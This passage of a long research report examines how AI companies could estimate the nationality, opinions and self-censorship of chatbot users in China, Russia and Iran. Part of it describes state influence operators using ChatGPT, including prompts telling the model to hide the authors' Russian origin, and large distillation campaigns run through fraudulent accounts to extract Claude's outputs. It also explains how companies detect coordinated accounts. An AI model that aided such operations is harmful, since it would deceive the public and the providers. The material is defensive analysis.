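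The starting odds matter as much as the clues. If only 50 of the 1,000 accounts were from the mainland, the same evidence would give a probability of about 39% instead of 75%. Nobody outside the company knows the true number, and the company may not either. It could estimate the number from the change in use during the October holiday. If mainland users normally halve their use that week, and use from Singapore addresses falls by 10%, then about a fifth of the normal use from those addresses comes from the mainland. Chinese tourists who visit Singapore that week and use Claude there would make the estimate too low.

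Labeling every account above 50% as Chinese would overcount mainland users. If the company went by language alone, it would count the 180 mainland users and 120 residents who write in Chinese as 300 mainland users, when there are only 200. Adding up the probabilities across all 1,000 accounts gives the right total if the percentages are right. It also avoids attaching a guessed nationality to each person's record, which could endanger them if the record leaked.

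The example leaves out a third group, people from the mainland who now live in Singapore. Whether they belong in the data depends on the research question. They grew up under the Chinese state, but they can write to a chatbot without a VPN and with less fear of the police, so a study of how people behave under censorship should exclude them.

### Persian and Russian speakers abroad

A Persian conversation from a German IP address could come from someone in Iran with a VPN, an Iranian who has emigrated to Germany, or an Afghan refugee. Vocabulary helps identify Afghans, many of whom call a university *pohantun* where Iranians say *daneshgah*. Telling an emigrant from someone still in Iran is much harder, because the two may have gone to the same school and still talk every day.

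Iran's internet shutdowns offer an unusual way to separate users in Iran from emigrants. Suppose a company received 10,000 Persian conversations a day from German addresses before the shutdown that began on 8 January 2026, and 4,000 a day during it. If emigrants used the assistant as much as usual during the shutdown, about 60% of the earlier conversations came from Iran. If they used it 25% more because they were worried about their families, their normal number would be 3,200 a day, and Iran's share would be 68%. The true share would be slightly higher still, because some of the 4,000 conversations came from the few people in Iran who kept their access. The estimate would not cover Iranians who were reaching ChatGPT by other routes at the time.

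Russian is spread across more countries. It is a common language in Kazakhstan, Belarus, Israel and parts of Ukraine, and many Russians have emigrated since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A Russian-language account with an address in Kazakhstan may well belong to a Kazakh citizen who has never lived in Russia. Mobile internet cuts in Russia are less useful for separating users there from Russian speakers elsewhere, because the cuts are usually regional and many people can switch to a home connection.

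### When to report a language group

If a company can't tell which users are in a country, it can report on a language group and label it as one. "Persian-language users" is a less interesting category than "Iranians", but it describes the data accurately. The category leaves out some people in Iran, such as someone in Tehran who asks about code in English or someone in Tabriz who writes in Azerbaijani.

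A figure for a language group is a mixture:

group figure = (share in the country × figure in the country) + (share abroad × figure abroad).

Suppose 22% of Persian conversations from German addresses concern religion. Among the accounts that stayed active during the shutdown, which mostly belong to people outside Iran, the figure was 10% in the weeks before the shutdown. If 60% of the conversations from German addresses came from Iran, the figure for those is (22 − 0.4 × 10) ÷ 0.6 = 30%. If the share from Iran is between 50% and 80%, the result is between 34% and 25%. Throughout that range, people connecting from Iran ask about religion much more than the emigrants do, so the company could reasonably publish the range as an estimate for its users in Iran. If the range is too wide to show which group asks more, the company should publish only the figure for the language.

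Even an average for a single language can mislead. On the war in Ukraine, a Russian-language average would combine the views of people in Belgorod, Russia, with those of people in Kharkiv, Ukraine, about 75 kilometres away across the front. A company that can't separate the two groups shouldn't publish a Russian-language average on the war.

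## Separating ordinary users from state operators and automated accounts

Even a conversation that really comes from China, Russia or Iran may come from a state-linked operator or from software collecting answers to train another model. Both connect through the same VPNs and resellers as ordinary users, so companies have to identify them by their behaviour.

### The operators OpenAI has found

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user asked ChatGPT to polish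 a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

The user mostly had ChatGPT edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the reports, the operations involved 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams elsewhere and thousands of fake accounts. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

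OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, so it searched the public internet for traces of what the reports described. Some matches are weak evidence, such as a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, because Voice of America had covered false claims of Jie's death in 2023 and the user could have read about them. A hashtag in the Takaichi report is better evidence, because hardly anyone outside the campaign would have known about it. The hashtag was a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI found small numbers of posts using it from late October, many by newly created accounts. The reports may still exaggerate, since the user presumably wrote them for superiors.

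Most of this would look like office work in usage data. A program that sorts conversations by task would classify the status reports as editing, along with thousands of sales summaries.

OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users wrote prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The ChatGPT user was therefore very likely supplying those accounts, though OpenAI couldn't confirm how the text reached them. This evidence links the user to Rybar but doesn't show that a government office gave the orders.

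OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese groups. One posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI judged from work reports its members uploaded that they were likely employees of a private technology company serving provincial governments. The other group criticised American tariffs and asked for cartoons that left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its members asked for risk assessments of protests and petitioners, as police would, and one called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI thought this group was likely serving the Communist Party's interests but couldn't establish which institution its members belonged to.

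The Iranian cases follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes users who wrote in Persian and asked for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. X accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted the comments. OpenAI had banned the same operation the previous August. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports a newer case, in which operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran, but OpenAI named no organisation. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the invented names, "Michael Harrison", had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. This makes the Iranian link more credible but does not show who was in charge.

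#### How sure OpenAI was

In most of these cases, OpenAI is more confident about where the accounts were than about who employed the people using them. Researchers need to know who employed them, because the clues to location also fit ordinary users. One group in the February report claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy and drafted emails inviting American officials and analysts to paid consultations. Its members wrote in simplified characters, which are uncommon in Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. A genuine recruiter in Shenzhen could leave much the same record, and OpenAI concluded only that the group possibly intended to recruit sources for a foreign intelligence service.

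Companies have one advantage over people who see only the finished posts, because they can also read the prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who told ChatGPT, in Russian, to remove any sign that they were Russian from their English comments. OpenAI considered it "very likely" that they were in Russia.

Some operators also have ordinary lives outside this work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If either of them used the same account for coursework or relationship advice, those conversations would be as genuine as any other student's.

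### Distillation by Chinese laboratories

Distillation adds far more messages to the records than these influence campaigns seem to. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each.

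Anthropic says it identified each company with "high confidence". Technical details of the requests led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is better evidence than OpenAI had in most of its cases, but it links the requests to companies, not to the state. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of such campaigns, but does not say it ordered them. Beijing rejects the agencies' claims.

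A request written to train a model doesn't express anyone's private interest, so a study of values can mostly ignore who ordered it. Most of the requests concerned coding and reasoning, so they would make Chinese users look even more interested in software than they are. DeepSeek's campaign was smaller but could distort the findings more. Some of its prompts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. Someone counting topics would see a burst of Chinese interest in dissidents and could easily mistake it for curiosity or courage.

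The volumes have since grown. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million a day, or about 850 each, far more than a person could type.

Other bulk traffic contains real people's questions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its chatbot, Kimi. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Those customers thought they were writing to a Chinese company, so they may have been more careful than people who knowingly use Claude. Their questions would appear in Anthropic's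 logs, where an analyst could mistake them for questions from people who had got past the firewall.

### Why the cases give no rate

None of these reports shows what share of Chinese, Russian or Iranian traffic comes from operators or automated accounts. They list cases that the companies detected and decided to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of users in each country, which is unknown.

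We can't reliably estimate how many state operators in China use ChatGPT by multiplying the 300 operators in one province by the country's 31 mainland provinces and regions, which would give 9,300. The same reports described teams that ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, and the campaign posts that OpenAI found online didn't appear to come from its models. Outsiders can't rule out that only one of the 300 had a ChatGPT account.

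Some operators will also be missing from any national count. Anthropic found attackers using stolen API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a model. Anthropic's records then list the activity under the key's legitimate owner, which could be a firm in another country.

A company could estimate the share of accounts run by operators by investigating accounts at random instead of waiting for suspicious ones. If investigators looked closely at 300 randomly chosen accounts from a national group and found no operators, the true share would probably be below 1%. A common rule of thumb is that when none are found, the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number checked. If investigators could recognise only half of all operators, the limit would be about 2%. They would have to read ordinary people's conversations, so they should keep only the final count.

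### How 2% of users can send 29% of messages

State operators can send a large share of messages even if they are a small share of users. Suppose 1,000 people have one account each, and 20 of them are operators. If each operator sends 100 messages and everyone else sends five, the operators, who are 2% of users, send 2,000 of the 6,900 messages, or 29%.

Suppose also that 90% of the operators' messages concern politics, compared with 10% of ordinary users' messages. A count of all messages would then put politics at 33%, more than three times the true figure for ordinary users. As with selection bias, the error is the operators' share of the data (29%) times the 80-point gap between the two groups, or about 23 percentage points. Ratings would be skewed in the same way if the operators also rated more answers, even if nobody was flooding the ratings to change the model.

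The table compares some remedies. In the last two rows, the company removes 15 of the 20 operators and 10 ordinary users it mistook for operators.

| Rule | Operators' share of the data | Estimated share about politics (true figure 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count every message | 29% | 33% |
| Count at most 10 messages per account | 3.9% | 13% |
| Give every account the same weight | 2% | 11.6% |
| Remove suspected operators, then count messages | 9.3% | 17.5% |
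| Remove suspected operators, then weight accounts equally | 0.5% | 10.4% |

#### Counting people and capping heavy accounts

Giving each account the same weight removes most of the distortion from state operators and automated accounts, and the company doesn't have to identify any operators. Comparing the result with a plain message count is also an easy way to detect the distortion. If the share for politics falls from 33% to 12% when each account counts equally, a small number of busy accounts produced most of the original figure. Those accounts might belong to journalists, so someone still has to review them.

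Capping the number of messages counted from each account is a compromise for studies in which the amount of use matters. A low cap removes most of the operators' messages, but also most of what a full-time programmer writes. It underrepresents people who share a reseller's account most of all. If 50 customers share one account and the cap is 10 messages, the data will contain one message for every five customers.

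Both rules assume that each person has one account. If the 20 operators opened 20 accounts each and spread the same 2,000 messages across them, each account would send five messages, the same as an ordinary user. Operators would then hold 400 of 1,380 accounts, or 29%, and neither rule would reduce their share. This is plausible, since Moonshot's relayed requests averaged about 56 per account over ten days, or five or six a day.

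#### Removing coordinated groups

To catch operators who spread their work across many accounts, a company has to look for accounts that behave as a group. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic also gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is harmless by itself but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

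Removing a group of suspect accounts can also remove real users. Anthropic found a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many such customers there were, but some could be people a study of China is meant to include. It would be better to remove only the repetitive requests and keep the rest of the network's traffic in a separate group, so that an analyst could compare results with and without it.

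Repeated text can also be misleading. Forty pupils who paste in the same homework question will look coordinated, and so will office workers who copy a popular prompt from a website. Requiring a second sign of coordination, such as a shared payment method, would avoid flagging most of them.

When operators are rare, even a low error rate can mean that ordinary users make up a large share of the accounts removed. In the table's example, the company wrongly removes only about 1% of ordinary users, but they make up 10 of the 25 accounts it removes. They probably wouldn't be a random sample of ordinary users. OpenAI relied partly on police terms to assess the tariff group, and a traffic officer in Shanghai who wants a memo shortened would use some of the same words. Removing such people would leave civil servants underrepresented in the data, and they may support the government more than most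 people do.

None of these remedies would help much with records from Iran's internet shutdowns, when the state had approved many of the people still online and few of them were ordinary users.

### Why filtering by opinion goes wrong

Deleting messages that sound like propaganda can also remove the views of ordinary users who support the government. Suppose that 1,000 people, each counted once, discuss their government with a chatbot. Twenty are operators, who all praise it. Of the 980 ordinary users, 400 support it and 580 oppose it.

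In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 accounts, 20 belong to state operators who all express support for the government, and 400 of the 980 ordinary users sincerely support it. True support among ordinary users is therefore 40.8%. Including the operators raises the figure to 42%, an error of just over one point. If a filter for pro-government language removes all 20 operators and half of the sincere supporters, measured support falls to 200 out of 780, or 25.6%, an error of about 15 points. A stricter filter that removed every pro-government message would leave only opponents, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that everyone who gets past the firewall opposes the government.

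If a filter removed real government supporters along with state operators, the error would be hard to notice because many people abroad already expect to see few supporters. Going by Levada's figures, most VPN users in Russia probably approve of Putin. An analyst who finds hardly any supporters in the cleaned data should therefore suspect first that the filter removed them.

An opinion filter would also miss many operators. The data centre group wrote about household electricity bills and had no need to praise China. OpenAI notes that foreign operations have long latched onto "sincerely held beliefs", so their messages can match those of sincere people. The Chinese police user's reports described fake accounts on the social network Bluesky that posed as leading dissidents. The filter would mistake a request to write a post for one of these accounts for a critic's opinion and let it through.

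Filtering by the kind of request is safer. Operators repeatedly asked for batches of short comments to post under other names, and the data centre group also asked for code to automate logging in to many accounts. A rule against using such requests as evidence of opinion can apply equally to praise and criticism. It would also exclude the work of advertising copywriters and press officers, but that work isn't evidence of what they believe either. The company wouldn't have to decide who works for a state, and it could keep the same person's other conversations, such as a police officer's questions about a child's fever.

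Analysts can test whether a filter for state operators and automated accounts is filtering by opinion. They take a sample of messages, rewrite each one to express the opposite opinion, and run both versions through the filter. If it removes "write me thirty comments praising the new law" but keeps "write me thirty comments attacking the new law", it is filtering by opinion.

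## Allowing for fear and self-censorship in conversations

Even after a developer removes state operators and automated accounts, the remaining users may not write freely. Some never ask a question that worries them. Others disguise it, for example by requesting a story set in an unnamed country, or write something they don't believe because it is safe. The person in Shiraz could close the app, ask about a daughter in a novel, or praise religious law before asking how to get around it.

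The effects of these habits add up. Suppose 60 of 100 users support their government and 40 oppose it. If 20 opponents stay silent, 60 of the other 80 users (75%) express support. If ten more opponents pretend to support the government, the figure rises to 70 of 80, or 87.5%. If five of the remaining ten opponents put their criticism into short stories that the analyst's software files under fiction, the analyst counts 70 supporters among 75 users, or 93%.

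Software can easily miss disguised questions. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to identify political messages in 4.3 million public conversations and told them to exclude fictional and role-play politics. That rule also excludes real political questions disguised as fiction. An analyst could search the fiction for telling details, such as an invented country where sons inherit twice as much as daughters, but a novelist might write the same thing.

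### Experiments with reminders of surveillance

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of fear in Kazakhstan, where the government has repeatedly monitored internet traffic and the authorities killed hundreds of people during protests in January 2022. In November 2023, 5,025 people took an online survey. Karpa randomly gave each person a standard introduction, a reminder that the government might be able to see what they did online, or an assurance that encryption kept their answers confidential.

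The survey then asked whether it was justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, or for Russia to invade Ukraine. People could choose "prefer not to answer". A harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week served as a check.

The reminder raised refusals on the three sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average and had no effect on the harmless one. Most of the increase came from the protest question, where refusals rose from 28.6% to about 32.5%. The promise of privacy made no measurable difference. People may not have believed it, or it may have been a weaker message than the reminder. Either way, a developer can't assume that a privacy notice will get frightened users to speak openly.

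The 3.3 points measure only how one more reminder affected people who already lived under surveillance. Without a reminder, 29% to 32% of people declined to answer the sensitive questions, and the experiment can't show how many of them were afraid and how many had no opinion.

The reminder mainly affected people who followed foreign media. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else, although they were more willing to answer overall. People who use blocked assistants probably resemble this group, so their conversations may be fairly frank in quiet times and become much more guarded after an arrest. Karpa points out that everyone else may already have been so cautious that a reminder could hardly make them more so.

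Refusals can look like a change of opinion. With the standard introduction, 25.1% called the invasion justified and 43.3% called it unjustified. After the reminder, the figures were 26.0% and 39.2%. Among those who gave an opinion, support for the invasion rose from 37% to 40%. The difference could be due to chance, but anyone who saw only those answers might conclude that the war was becoming more popular.

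Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* compares online monitoring with informers. In March 2019, 539 students at two Chinese universities filled in questionnaires on paper, so that worries about online monitoring wouldn't affect their answers. They read about a university that moved students into a worse dormitory without a refund, and students who planned to petition the education ministry. In one version the university used informers to find out who took part, in another it monitored the students online, and in a third it didn't know who took part.

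The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after learning about the surveillance. On average they expected about 44% of their hall to join the petition. Online monitoring lowered that expectation by 15.8 points and informers lowered it by 17.9. Online monitoring also made students less willing to complain to the ministry or voice discontent online, but hardly affected what they would say to fellow students. A chat log may therefore contain much less criticism than people voice in person.

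Xu's analysis suggests that surveillance discourages protest largely because people expect others to stay away. That expectation could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to have an assistant draft a petition, but it shouldn't affect someone who privately asks about inheritance, since that question doesn't depend on anyone else.

### How list experiments measure concealed opinions

The refusals in Karpa's study show that some people withheld answers, but they can't show who answered falsely. To estimate how common false answers are, known as preference falsification, political scientists often use a list experiment, in which each person reports how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones.

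Suppose 1,000 people read three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. They agree with 1.5 on average. Another 1,000 people, chosen at random, read the same statements plus "I support the president", and agree with 2.1 on average. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.6 should come from the added statement, which means about 60% support the president. If 85% say they do when asked directly, then 25 percentage points of that support appear to be false.

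Hiding the answers makes the estimate less precise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points. The method also doesn't hide the answer of anyone who agrees with all four statements or with none, so researchers look for a set of harmless statements that few people would entirely accept or entirely reject.

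The table gives some results. The Chinese figures come from two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people.

| Country and period | Opinion | Agreed when asked directly | Estimate from lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
| China, 2020 | China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |
| Russia, early 2015 | Supports Vladimir Putin | About 87% | About 80% |
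| Russia, harmless comparison | Supports Fidel Castro | 60% | 51% |

People in China also concealed the fear itself. Only 8% of those unwilling to protest said directly that they feared the consequences. The lists suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting.

Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found gaps of 16 to 22 points on four common measures of support for the Chinese regime. Other estimates for China range from no gap to the 28 points that *Making the List* cites. Researchers also disagree about who conceals most. Robinson and Tannenberg found the largest gaps among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, which partly describes the people who get past the firewall, but the 2020 surveys found no special discontent among the urban elite.

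Concealment can reverse a comparison between groups. In the 2020 surveys, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese, the majority, to say directly that they supported Xi. When the surveys used lists instead of direct questions, estimated support was about 20 points higher among the Han. A developer who compared what Uyghur and Han users write about the government could easily misjudge which group is more supportive.

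#### Why the Russian results are disputed

In Russia, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) concluded from list experiments in 2015 that Putin's popularity was largely real. When they repeated the experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022, they estimated his support at 10 to 20 percentage points below the polls. But in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), they doubted that fear explained the gap, because list experiments also produced lower estimates of support for people whom Russians can safely discuss.

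They explain this problem in an article for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. One of their lists named three foreign politicians, and half the respondents saw a version that also included Fidel Castro. Russians have little reason to lie about Castro, yet the list estimate of his support was nine points lower than the estimate from the direct question. They call this artificial deflation, and it may happen because some people count less carefully when a list is longer.

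Later comparisons of this kind found larger gaps. The Russian investigative outlet IStories (2024), which disputes the researchers' reading, reports gaps of about 22 points for Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and 12 for Pavel Grudinin, who came second in the 2018 presidential election. If Putin's support were 20 points lower in the lists than in the polls, subtracting a nine-point gap would leave 11 points of false support, and subtracting a 22-point gap would leave none. Frye and colleagues think that on balance Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

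Some of the Chinese gap could be artificial deflation too. But people who suspect that the authorities can trace an online survey may give safe answers even in a list, which would create an error in the other direction.

The amount of concealment probably also varies between countries. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) compared how often people declined to answer survey questions about their government. People in many authoritarian countries declined no more often than people in democracies, though China was an exception. It would be a mistake to apply an estimate of concealment in China to Iran.

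These studies show that concealment can exceed 20 percentage points when survey respondents answer direct questions about a leader. That estimate can't be used to adjust the support found in chat logs, because hardly any users there are answering such a question. Zu found that only 8.2% of political conversations in WildChat contained a user's own view.

### Whether people are franker with chatbots

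No published study appears to measure self-censorship in chatbot logs from people under authoritarian rule. The closest is Zu's study of WildChat, in which 4.0% of conversations from authoritarian countries were political, compared with 3.1% of those from democracies. If 8.2% of the political conversations from authoritarian countries contained an opinion, about three in every 1,000 conversations from those countries would contain a political opinion.

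The higher share doesn't show that people in authoritarian countries were unafraid, since it might have been higher still without fear. Zu suggests that they may have turned to AI because other information was censored, or that those who took the trouble to reach a foreign chatbot may have been unusually interested in politics.

People are probably franker with a chatbot than with a pollster, because no stranger is listening and other citizens can't see the conversation. In *Reputational Self-Censorship*, a study of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, Chen (2021) argues that people there also withhold political views for fear of what fellow citizens will think. A private chat should mostly remove that fear.

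Some evidence from freer settings supports this. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* reports that 32% of American AI users had told a chatbot something they hadn't told anyone else. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in showing how much people reveal. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI interviewer as with a human one. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, found that they tended to reveal too much to a chatbot that interviewed them. They disclosed fewer personal details if they could edit the transcript afterwards with AI help.

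People sometimes hold back for reasons unrelated to fear. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 participants felt more comfortable because nobody was watching or judging them, but others gave shallower answers because they felt no need to make an effort for a machine. A curt message in a log could reflect this lack of effort rather than fear.

In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues tested how reminders of data collection affect ordinary internet use in Switzerland. Over six weeks in 2023, they sent 827 people up to 19 prompts, some of which described how companies and states collect personal data. After reading one of these descriptions, people felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions or disclosing personal details than they did at other times. But those who read more descriptions overall weren't reliably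 less comfortable than those who read fewer. The study measured how people felt, and they may have gone on searching as usual.

The findings are compatible if people fear different things. Someone with an embarrassing illness mainly fears another person's judgement, so they may find it easier to tell a machine. Someone in Iran who criticises the government has more reason to fear the written record that a chat creates. So people in authoritarian countries may be very open with an assistant about their marriages and still avoid politics.

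A log also lacks the signs that help an interviewer recognise a guarded answer, so a developer who reads a bland paragraph about the government can't see whether its author was nervous. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing is Disturbing*, describe 50 interviews in China in 2023. In four of them, the interviewer took only handwritten notes, and the people interviewed were evasive from the start and looked tense.

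Researchers can learn more by watching people write. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a study that recorded ten students thinking aloud as they used a chatbot, to learn why they disclosed or withheld sensitive information. Using this method in Iran could put participants at risk, because the recordings would include what they were afraid to type.

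### Comparing topics before and after a crackdown

A developer could look for fear by checking whether people drop certain topics after a wave of arrests or a new law. Festic and colleagues summarise earlier studies of this kind, which found that visits to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles and sensitive Google searches both fell after Edward Snowden revealed American mass surveillance in June 2013.

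Iran's July 2026 list of hostile media would be a suitable event. Suppose politics falls from 6% to 4% of conversations among Persian-speaking users in Iran, and from 6% to 5.5% among Persian speakers abroad. The change in Iran beyond the general trend is

(4 − 6) − (5.5 − 6) = −1.5 percentage points.

With 5,000 conversations in each group and period, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points, so the company could only just detect this change. If some people contributed many conversations each, the true margin would be wider.

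A crackdown can reduce the number of political conversations by frightening people, but also by disrupting connections, which changes who is online. Following the same accounts over time would help separate these causes, although frightened people may abandon an account and open another. Checking several harmless topics would also help. If conversations about recipes fall as much as those about politics, loss of access is the more likely cause.

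News can raise the share of conversations that are political, even when fear lowers it. Zu studied how conversations changed when the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 presidential election. The political share rose by 3.9 points among American users and by 1.0 point elsewhere. A wave of arrests is also news, so curiosity could offset fear and leave the share unchanged. A new law can raise the share if people ask what it prohibits. The company should count those questions separately from other political ones.

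The event that prompts a crackdown may itself change opinions. Xu also studied the explosions that killed 173 people in the Chinese port of Tianjin in August 2015, after which online surveillance and censorship increased about tenfold. People surveyed just after the explosions were less confident that they could speak freely than people surveyed just before. Their view of the regime worsened too, but Xu thinks the disaster probably caused that.

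People usually hear about a law before it takes effect, so some may change their behaviour early. This makes an unexpected arrest easier to study than a law with a long public debate. Zu avoided a similar problem by using the announcement of the election winner rather than election day, whose date everyone knew in advance.

Even a well-designed comparison detects only a change in fear. If people have avoided a subject for ten years, another arrest may not change how often they discuss it.

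### Comparing temporary chats with saved ones

Some assistants offer temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history and the company normally deletes after a short time. If 9% of temporary chats in Russia are about politics, but only 3% of saved ones are, some people may be hiding those questions from police who could search their phones.

If politics is three times as common in Russian users' temporary chats as in their saved ones, they may be hiding those conversations from the state. They may also be hiding them from a husband, a parent or a colleague who borrows the phone. Or people who know about temporary chats may be more interested in both technology and politics. The company could compare the gap with the one in a freer country. If politics is also three times as common in temporary chats in Germany, the Russian figures are weak evidence of fear of the state.

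An experiment would give a clearer answer. The company could show the temporary option prominently to a random half of users and compare all conversations from both halves. If political questions were more common across all chats in the first half, some people had probably been holding them back. If they were equally common in both halves, people may only have moved their questions from regular chats to temporary ones. Karpa's result suggests that the prominent option might well have no effect, but that wouldn't prove that users were unafraid, since they might not trust it.

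Such an experiment could also do harm. A notice about temporary chats might persuade someone to write something dangerous, even though a court can order a company to keep those chats. Reminding users of surveillance, as Karpa did in a survey, would be worse because it would frighten people away from a service they may need. The company should count topics as messages arrive instead of keeping temporary chats for study.

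### Comparing foreign and domestic assistants

If people in China discuss politics less on a domestic assistant than on ChatGPT, fear may not be the only reason. The authorities can reach a Chinese company's records more easily, but the two assistants also have different users. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China and asked whether officials could be trusted to deal with the challenges of AI. If people who trust the government prefer DeepSeek, DeepSeek users may ask fewer critical questions because they have fewer criticisms. Comparing people who use both assistants would be better, although they are likely to be unusual.

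The assistants also respond differently. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that the Chinese chatbot Kimi gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. Users who get such refusals will soon stop asking, whether or not they are afraid, so fewer of these requests will appear in the log. Filters that delete questions would have a similar effect.

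If a domestic assistant's log contains few requests for help with petitions, the cause could be users' fear, the model's refusals or both. Xu's students became less willing to join a petition when they expected surveillance, and Chinese models refuse requests that could help people organise more often than requests that only express a political opinion. An analyst could look only at each new user's first message, before the assistant has refused them anything, but some users will already have heard what it won't answer.

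Foreign assistants aren't a neutral standard either. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes research showing that government-influenced text can affect how American models answer in other languages. A Chinese user who gets an evasive answer from ChatGPT might stop asking about politics there as well.

### Silence caused by indifference or work

People who never mention politics may not care about it, or may use the assistant only for work. In WildChat, politics came up in 2.3% of conversations from North America, a lower share than in authoritarian countries. Few of these North American users were probably avoiding politics for fear of arrest, so a low share alone is not evidence of fear.

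The rest of a person's conversations can help explain why they don't mention their own government. If they ask only for spreadsheet formulas, they probably just use the assistant for work. But someone who asks about the French Revolution, Turkish elections and the duties of a citizen, and never about their own government, may be avoiding the subject.

A developer could measure self-censorship by comparing questions about domestic politics with questions about foreign politics. Suppose German users ask about German politics three times as often as about American politics, while Russian users ask about Russian politics only half as often as about American politics. The difference would suggest that Russians avoid asking about their own politics, since users who were bored by politics or busy with work would have little reason to ask about American politics instead. But Russians might also get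 their domestic news from Telegram, or think that a foreign assistant knows little about Russian politics. Some may have stopped following politics because they can't change anything, and would have no questions even if they felt safe.

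## What a rating or a question says about a person's values

A rating can be hard to interpret even when the user writes without fear. Suppose a user in Chengdu asks ChatGPT in Chinese whether Taiwan is part of China. The answer explains Beijing's claim and Taiwan's separate elected government, and the user presses thumbs-down. The user could be a supporter of Beijing, a critic of Beijing who wanted a plain "no", or someone with no strong opinion who noticed a wrong date.

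### What could explain one thumbs-down

| Possible cause | Further information that would support it |
|---|---|
| Disagreement | The user argues back, or had already stated a different view |
| A factual error | The user corrects a name or date, and the correction is right |
| Poor Chinese | Native readers find the text clumsy, and equally clumsy answers about cooking get as many thumbs-downs |
| A refusal | The answer avoids the question, and the user asks it again in other words |
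| A lecturing tone | A version with the same facts and no moral advice gets fewer thumbs-downs |
| Fear of leaving approval on record | The user carries on as if satisfied, for example by asking for more detail |

A rating of an answer about Taiwan is evidence of the user's view of Taiwan only if it reflects disagreement with the answer, and the analyst still has to find out which way the user disagrees. A rating can also have several causes at once. If the user paid a reseller for access, another model may have written the answer.

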